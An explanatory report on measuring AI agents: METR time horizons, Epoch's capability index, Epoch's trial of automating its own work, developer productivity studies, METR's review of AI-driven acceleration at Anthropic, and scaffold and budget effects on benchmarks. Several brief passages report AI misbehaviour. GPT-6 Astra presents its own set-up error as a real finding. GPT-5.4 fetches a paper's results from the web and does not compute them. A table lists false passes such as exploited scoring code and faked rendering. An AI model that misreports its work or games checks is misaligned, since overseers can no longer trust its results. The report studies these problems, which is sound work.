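### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time needs someone to check its work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam applied a stricter standard, estimating how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. From OpenAI's data, he estimated about 16 minutes, which is higher than OpenAI's own figures imply because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimated about nine minutes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

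Naam compares these times with estimates based on benchmarks. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's results on many tests. Among the models METR had measured, each rise of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Applied to newer models, this rule gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google figure. Naam concludes that charts of benchmark horizons are badly misleading about what agents can do at work. He finds a gap of more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress.

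Extrapolating from ECI scores explains only a little of the gap. METR had already put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

A larger part of the gap may come from differences in whose time the estimates measure. METR uses the times of newcomers to a project, who in its small comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe people who know the systems well, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps should be divided by 5 to 18, leaving a gap of roughly 2 to 8 times. Naam knew about this problem but put the difference at up to ten times, which would leave a gap of 3 to 4 times.

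This correction is uncertain because METR's comparison used only a few issues from its own software. OpenAI's September report also refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the estimates describe a capable outsider, no correction for speed is needed, and the original gap remains.

Several other things could account for what is left. One is that a high threshold is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete and to successes that the classifier records as failures. If these two problems spoiled 15% of tasks at every length, agents would have to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.86 from the earlier examples, the measured 80% horizon would then be only a fifth of the true one, while the measured 50% horizon would be about two-thirds of the true one. Naam's adjustment to the OpenAI figure already corrects for some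 of this, so the effect on that figure should be smaller.

Human intervention could also lower the measured rate. Nobody steps in while METR tests an agent, but a researcher who sees an agent doing something odd may correct it straight away. The task then doesn't count as unaided, even if the agent would have noticed the mistake itself. Researchers may also use cheaper models or stop a run earlier than an evaluator would.

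The remaining explanation is that real work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and depend on other people. An agent may write a correct function and still fail because another team changed the file format. METR had found that models did worse on messier tasks even within its own fairly tidy suite, so this probably accounts for some of the gap. This explanation bears most directly on whether a model could do a senior engineer's job.

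Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The published success rates allow a rough check. If METR's formula is fitted to the two time bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints), it gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
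| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, since he used more data and adjusted it. The 80% row is also extrapolated from much longer tasks. Even so, the same data can support very different accounts of progress. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace METR has found on its own tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much more likely to complete a job of several hours, but the curve gives little evidence that they became dependable on short ones. The 80% horizon could also stay low while agents improve if a fixed share of requests is impossible or misjudged.

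Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an employer can hand over several hours of work and expect it back finished. The evidence that real-world progress is slow is weaker, because it depends on a high threshold and only a few months of data.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

OpenAI's classifier had to judge success from the evidence available. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath and MirrorCode, could check quality better because it tested models on its own regular work and graded them against the standards it applies to employees. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October. It covered five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects,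 and required models to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

Each task has a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain or do. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items.

That doesn't mean the models were about two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee, because the items they met may have been the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. According to Hong and colleagues, the models' work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

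Most of the failures were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would first have suspected the set-up. This mistake is more serious than a program crash because a manager who read only the conclusion might have believed it.

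Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to make a graphic and gave it many examples of its house style, but the model included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer with the same assignment produced a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required them to infer a standard from examples.

Epoch repeated the trial with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. Those two had the highest ECI scores at the time, so leading on benchmarks did not mean a model could do this work unaided.

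The result slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks when models master them, the models will always appear to be failing at everything that remains. The standard is also strict, since people's first drafts often need revision too. Still, the trial is good evidence that in late 2026 the best models could not take over these jobs without someone checking and repairing the results. It is weaker evidence about engineering, because much of the work was research and design.

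### Timing developers with and without AI

An agent that needs checking can still save time. In an internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. In a survey of 101 staff described by iXBT, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power.

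The people who gave these answers work for a company that sells agents, and none of them actually had to give up any colleagues. People can also be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time, as METR found in a randomised trial in early 2025.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment matters because developers who choose for themselves might use AI mainly on easy tasks, which would make it look faster than it is.

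Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced that time by 20%.

The developers in this trial knew their projects very well, so they had little to gain from having AI explain the code. They also had to spend time checking whether suggestions that looked correct broke unwritten conventions. Someone new to the project might have gained more. The trial is strong evidence about experienced maintainers using early-2025 models, but those models are long out of date.

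METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer AI tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes data suggesting that AI was now speeding developers up materially. But METR no longer considers the trial design reliable, because some developers who expected AI to make the work faster refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They didn't want to risk having to do those tasks without AI.

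For example, suppose a developer has two kinds of task, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI cuts the first kind to five hours and makes no difference to the second. If the study includes equal numbers of both, the measured time saving is 25%. If the developer withholds all the tasks of the first kind, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed.

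The other difficulty is that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, or three hours with an agent. If each task is timed separately, the agent looks slower, but a developer running three agents on three tasks can finish all of them in three hours instead of six. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest times.

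METR is looking for other methods, such as automatically analyzing records of agents' work. There is good evidence that AI now speeds up some experienced developers whom it used to slow down, but there is no reliable figure yet for how much time it saves.

### Counting code and experiments

Another approach is to measure how much people produce with AI instead of timing individual tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the company's legal staff, the increase was 13-fold. People are also giving AI larger tasks. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during 2026.

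Neither measure shows how much useful work agents did. An agent that tries a fix six times writes more than one that gets it right immediately, and a request for a day's work counts even if the agent fails. The number of experiments is closer to what researchers are trying to produce. OpenAI reports more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But it also had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Its researchers are contributing code faster too, though the company accepts that the link between the amount of code and research progress is uncertain.

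Extra output can also create work for other people. According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop", low-quality material that someone has to review closely before using it on a larger scale. If a team doubled its code changes and the share of bad ones stayed the same, it would have twice as many changes to review and twice as many bad ones to find. Reviewers might still approve code that works but is hard to maintain, which would make more work for whoever had to change it later.

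Even when all the extra code is good, a team may not finish many more products. To release a new version of a program, people must also decide what to build, review the code, test it and deal with users' problems, and faster coding doesn't directly shorten any of that. Suppose coding makes up 40% of the work for a release, AI makes it three times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Each release then takes 73% as long as it did, so the team can produce 36% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 67% more.

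Much of the remaining work is what employers expect senior engineers to do or supervise. OpenAI expects a similar pattern in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort and limit the pace of progress.

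## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

To compare two models that took different tests, researchers need other models that took both. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exam papers, and the usual solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Each estimate depends on the other, since a question is hard if able pupils get it wrong and a pupil is able if they get hard questions right. When enough test-takers have answered the same questions, only one set of abilities and difficulties fits the results well.

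Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to AI models, and Epoch AI uses their approach to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their formula treats a whole benchmark as if it were one exam question:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from METR's time-horizon formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score.

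### Three models and two tests

Inverting the formula turns a score s into a distance: a × (C − D) = ln(s/(1 − s)). A score of 20% gives −1.39, and 80% gives +1.39.

Suppose model 1 scores 20% on test A and model 2 scores 80%. On the harder test B, model 2 scores 20% and model 3 scores 80%. Models 1 and 3 have no test in common, but both can be compared with model 2. If both tests have a slope of 1, model 2 is 2.77 units above model 1 and model 3 is 2.77 units above model 2, so models 1 and 3 are 5.5 units apart. If test B has a slope of 2, the same gap in scores on B corresponds to half as much capability, and models 1 and 3 are 4.2 units apart.

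These four scores are equally consistent with both answers. The slope of test A doesn't matter, because it only sets the size of the unit. (Ho and colleagues set the slope of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 1 and its difficulty to 0.) The slope of B does matter, and finding it requires another model's scores on both tests. If model 4 scores 90% on A, it is 0.81 units above model 2. It should then score 36% on B if B's slope is 1, and 56% if the slope is 2.

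One extra model is rarely enough, though. If model 4 scores 56% on B but chance raised its score on A slightly from 88%, the slope of B comes out at 2.7 and the distance between models 2 and 3 is 1.0 units. If chance instead lowered its score on A from 92%, the slope is 1.5 and the distance is 1.8 units. Using many shared models averages out such errors, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. That gave them 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

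### Why the chain doesn't reach 2019

A model that connects an easy old test to a hard new one often scores near the top of the first or the bottom of the second, where scores are hard to convert. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% moves a model 0.04 units on the common scale, while going from 98% to 99% moves it 0.70. A couple of wrong answers in the official key can therefore change a strong model's position a lot. The simple formula also assumes that scores run from 0 to 100%, although guessing alone gets 25% on a test like MMLU.

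A benchmark cannot distinguish between models that all score zero on it. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was the much better model.

Epoch's trend for the ECI starts in March 2022, and it goes back that far only because Epoch added an older result for GPT-3.5. The index does not cover the three years before that, but METR's time horizon includes GPT-2.

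### What a single number captures

These are some of the capability estimates from the 2025 study:

| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 1.81 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 |

The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch's published index has the same structure but uses a scale that is easier to read, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

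One number per model predicts individual benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, as did Gemini models on GeoBench, which involves images. An earlier Epoch analysis found a second dimension in the data, which its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ in coding ability, so the index is a poor way to decide whether either works like a senior engineer.

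The estimates also depend on which benchmarks are included. Because the method uses average scores rather than individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without adding any information. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, since few models have done well on them yet.

### Converting index points into hours

To give the scale some meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. The resulting formula is

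50% time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, this gives a horizon of about three hours, between METR's two estimates of 2.3 and 3.6 hours. Each increase of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon.

The same conversion can be used to check Naam's rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the published index. In the original units they are 0.84 apart, or 0.68 if the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used. A doubling therefore takes between 4.5 and 5.5 points, which agrees with Naam's rule. Although the conversion formula is for the 50% horizon, METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at nearly the same rate.

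The rule is risky to apply beyond the models it was derived from. One forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, converted the rise in ECI from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings, which would take the time horizon from 12 hours to 87. Nobody has confirmed the 87-hour figure, because METR's task suite is reliable only up to around 16 hours, which is where it placed an early version of Mythos Preview. If each doubling took 40% more ECI points at this level, the estimate would be 49 hours.

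### Whether progress has sped up

With a long series on one scale, researchers can look for changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found one in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, or by a factor of 1.95. But when they tried their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An acceleration found this way is therefore weak evidence by itself that progress sped up.

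Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months of results, then moved the date forward and repeated.

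A single straight line predicted progress poorly on the first three measures. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, worked best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch does not give a precise growth rate.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and developers have not focused their training on this setup. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that models may not have improved as quickly at other kinds of work.

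A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. That slowdown had not happened by October 2026, at least at Anthropic.

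### METR's study of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up AI development. Anthropic gave it internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR published its conclusions on November 5.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking into account evidence it could not publish as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project share this view, but they still disagree about parts of it.

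This acceleration is separate from the one in 2024. METR's comparison period already includes a year of reasoning models, so METR found a further speedup.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of it, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a highly uncertain central estimate of 80%. If 80% is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own.

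In informal polls, employees estimated a far larger effect on their own work. Those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers little weight because people answered quickly and one person's gains don't carry over directly to the company. METR's 2025 trial had also shown that developers can badly misjudge whether AI saves them time.

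The 1.9 depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Infobae notes that Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. That reading is hard to maintain once the internal results are included.

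Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely too much on its judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. That makes its judgement valuable, but it is still one group's reading of evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations.

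METR also lists ways the estimate could be wrong. It could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, because other things helped Anthropic, or because progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. In the last case, if the normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR used for comparison, the 1.9 would fall to 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the tests.

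### Whether one point is always worth the same

Saying that progress is twice as fast means comparing two amounts of progress, which requires a scale with equal units. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as the step from 20°C to 30°C. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Most can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

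In the ECI, the size of a unit depends on the curve Epoch chose for the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis admits that this changes little in the overall picture, and worries more about the benchmarks themselves.

Researchers design benchmarks to separate current models. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited them. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The formula is supposed to correct for this difference, but it can do so only if every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. Otherwise, adding tests that favour the new models could make steady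 progress look like an acceleration.

METR's suite may have a similar seam between its one-step tasks and its much longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row 35% of the time, and raising its per-step accuracy to 95% raises that to 60%. A gain of 5 percentage points on one step becomes a gain of 25 points on ten, so measured progress should speed up once models move on to the long tasks. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted its failures on short tasks as successes, since that made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

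If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm the 2024 acceleration, because both have the same flaw at the same point. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration, which is consistent with both Lewis's explanation and Epoch's.

The argument is weaker against METR's finding at Anthropic. By October 2025 leading models were long past the one-step tasks and the first wave of reasoning benchmarks, so neither can explain a change of pace after that date. A later change in the benchmarks behind AECI could have the same effect, and readers can't rule that out with so much of the evidence removed. Lewis's broader point also still applies, because the 1.9 is a ratio of AECI points and another equally reasonable scale would give a different ratio.

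Some comparisons don't need a scale with equal units. If one company's model reaches a given level in June and a rival's reaches it in September, the gap is three months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

### Whether human time is any better

Time has equal units and a true zero, so a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. That ratio describes the tasks, and it doesn't follow that a model able to do the longer one is twice as capable as a model that can do only the shorter one.

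Lewis shows this with two estimates from METR, 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, the step between these two versions would be larger than everything AI had achieved before it, making up 59% of all progress since zero. Measured in doublings, the same step is 1.3 of the about 14.4 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6, or 9% of progress since GPT-2.

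Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the choice of scale. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, grows at a constant rate when measured in doublings but accelerates when measured in hours, because each gain is twice the last.

Lewis leans towards doublings because the time people need for tasks behaves that way. Studies of people taking tests find that the time needed rises exponentially with difficulty, and that a less able person takes a roughly constant multiple of a more able person's time. A ten-year-old might need thousands of times longer than a mathematics student to solve a university problem, yet few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. On this view, a task's length depends on who does it. For example, METR's maintainers and contractors took very different times to do the same jobs.

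Human time does work as a unit for a narrower question. An employer who wants to know how long a job an agent can do, at a given success rate and for a given kind of work, needs an answer in hours and doesn't need a theory of capability. But there is no special reason to use hours to measure how much better one model is than another. Lewis suggests that money might be the least bad unit.

### Predicting text as a yardstick

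OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring models by how well they predict text they have not seen, without using any tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, reports this measure for the company's models before any training to reason or follow instructions. Developers have always trained language models to predict text, so the measure could in principle cover every model since GPT-2.

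A model predicts each next fragment of text, and its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The average score is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In natural logarithms, this means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%.

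Small differences in loss can apparently matter a great deal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems after the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor models better.

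Nobody could have predicted those abilities from loss, so it has the same weakness as the other measures. A unit of loss is well defined, but it doesn't correspond to a definite amount of capability. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is easy to measure exactly but only loosely related to intelligence.

Loss also doesn't capture most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. METR's time horizon rose about a hundredfold between the same two models, from 3.5 minutes to around six hours. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that reasoning raises a model's capability without lowering its loss.

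Part of that flat stretch could come from how models split text into fragments. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 1,000. The average loss per fragment is 1.0 if the passage is split into 1,000 fragments and 1.25 if it is split into 800 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its splitting method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

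In November 2026, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Researchers would have expected a slowdown, based on the usual relationship between computing power and loss. OpenAI attributes the faster decline mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

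OpenAI's ratio of seven doesn't show that it sped up more than Anthropic, for which METR's ratio is 1.9. OpenAI's ratio is large because its earlier rate on this measure was low, largely because its gains at the time were coming from reasoning training and didn't show up in loss.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 by publishing his company's figures for loss and offering to collaborate, but he objected to using the measure to set limits. He argued that it leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would let them keep making models more capable without exceeding the limit.

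## Why a milestone on one test does not match a milestone on another

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon each sum up a model in one number, but the tests used to measure AI differ in almost every respect:

| Test | Unit of work | Scored by | Attempts allowed | Tools | Human reference | Known route to a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Four-option question | Answer key | One | Usually none | People with PhDs | Lucky guess |
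| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert question | Official answer | One | Optional | Experts in their own fields | Guess, or leaked answer |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level problem | Program | One per run | Code, web search | No score | Right answer, faulty argument |
| HumanEval | Single function | Unit tests | 1 to 100 | None | None | Too few tests |
| Informatics olympiad (IOI) | Contest problem | Hidden tests | 50 | Code | School contestants | Memorised past problem |
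| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fix | Project's tests | Usually one | Files, command line | None | Copied or memorised fix |
| METR time horizon | Task of seconds to days | Program | Six runs, averaged | Python, command line | Paid contractors | Exploited scoring code |
| MirrorCode | Whole program | Comparison of outputs | One long run | Original program | Estimated weeks | Memorised source code |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project | Human judges | One delivery | Vary by agent | Paid professional | Faked 3D rendering |
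| Epoch's own work | Employee's task | Rubric | No revisions | Workplace tools | Employee standard | Unnoticed wrong conclusion |

A model passes a GPQA Diamond question by choosing the right answer from four options, but it passes a Remote Labor Index task only if a judge thinks a reasonable client would accept the work. A score of 60% on one is therefore hardly comparable to 60% on the other.

Even on a single test, the score depends partly on conditions the evaluator chooses, such as the scaffold, the number of attempts, the budget and the pass mark.

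### The same model in different scaffolds

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%, partly because of a new scaffold and partly because the test was corrected. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the test first and then ran the same models in several scaffolds. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 20 in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold.

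The logs help explain the difference. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 often tried to read answers from chart images, which it almost never did in Codex CLI. Agents in CORE-Agent also rewrote broken research code from scratch more often. Across all the scaffolds, rewriting worked 68% of the time, compared with 95% for repairing the original code.

The best model can change with the scaffold too. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 20. In a third scaffold, OpenCode, Opus 4.6 solved 32 and GPT-5.4, at a higher reasoning setting, solved 33. One task shows how model and scaffold can interact. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 repaired them and passed, while GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

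Public leaderboards show similar differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 34% to 63% across nine scaffolds. The top thirty entries were within 9 percentage points of one another, so the choice of scaffold could easily affect a score more than the gaps that separate those entries in the ranking. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the teams behind the nine scaffolds also differed in skill and effort.

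METR (2026) found that changing the scaffold had almost no effect on two models' time horizons. Neither Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in Anthropic's Claude Code nor GPT-5's in Codex differed significantly from the same model's horizon in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Perhaps the choice of scaffold matters most when one leads the model into a bad strategy, and much less when all the options work reasonably well.

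*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate is 0.85 for the hard version of CORE-Bench and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58, but a ranking on OnlineMind2Web clearly needs checking in more than one scaffold.

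### More attempts and bigger budgets

Extra attempts help on many kinds of test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that letting models submit repeatedly raised scores on all five of its main benchmarks. Feedback on whether each answer was right helped most when the model could use it to keep searching. Olympiad contestants get such feedback, and NVIDIA's system used it between rounds of submissions.

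When a task gets several attempts, the score depends heavily on how someone chooses among them. In the SWE-bench entries, 285 of the 500 tasks were solved by all ten of the best agents, and 449 were solved by at least one. Someone who could always recognise a correct patch would get 90% from the group, compared with 79% from the best single agent. Someone who accepted only tasks that all ten had solved would get 57%. These attempts come from different agents, but the same problem arises when one agent tries ten times and nobody has a reliable way to choose.

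Evaluators also limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) an agent can read and write. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

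A token limit strongly affects time horizons because longer tasks use more tokens. In the institute's data, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A low limit therefore stops the agent on the longest tasks first and causes some of the failures that determine its time horizon.

The token limit also affects the apparent pace of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper with the higher limit. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every five months under the low limit would double about every three months under the high one. AISI keeps a low limit in some tests because models would otherwise succeed so often that their horizons could not be calculated.

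A larger token budget does not always improve a model's score. METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from the usual 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its normal budget. Readers can tell whether a token limit is lowering a model's score only if the evaluator reports results at several budgets.

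The cost of running an agent is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one agent cost nine times as much to run as another, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

### Where the pass mark falls

GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdko, a forum user. Grok 4 had the previous best horizon at 50%, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared it at 80%, so the ranking of earlier models also depended on the threshold.

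Tests also differ in how they score each piece of work. MirrorCode counts a near-perfect copy of gotree as a failure, though it would have scored 99.95% with partial credit. Epoch's trial on its own work gives partial credit, and the best models scored 65%. They would have scored zero under MirrorCode's rule, because Epoch would not have accepted their work on any task.

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when one error spoils the product, as it might in a compiler. Partial credit is more informative for a draft that a colleague will edit. An employer can't learn from either score how long the remaining corrections would take.

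### Which people a model has matched

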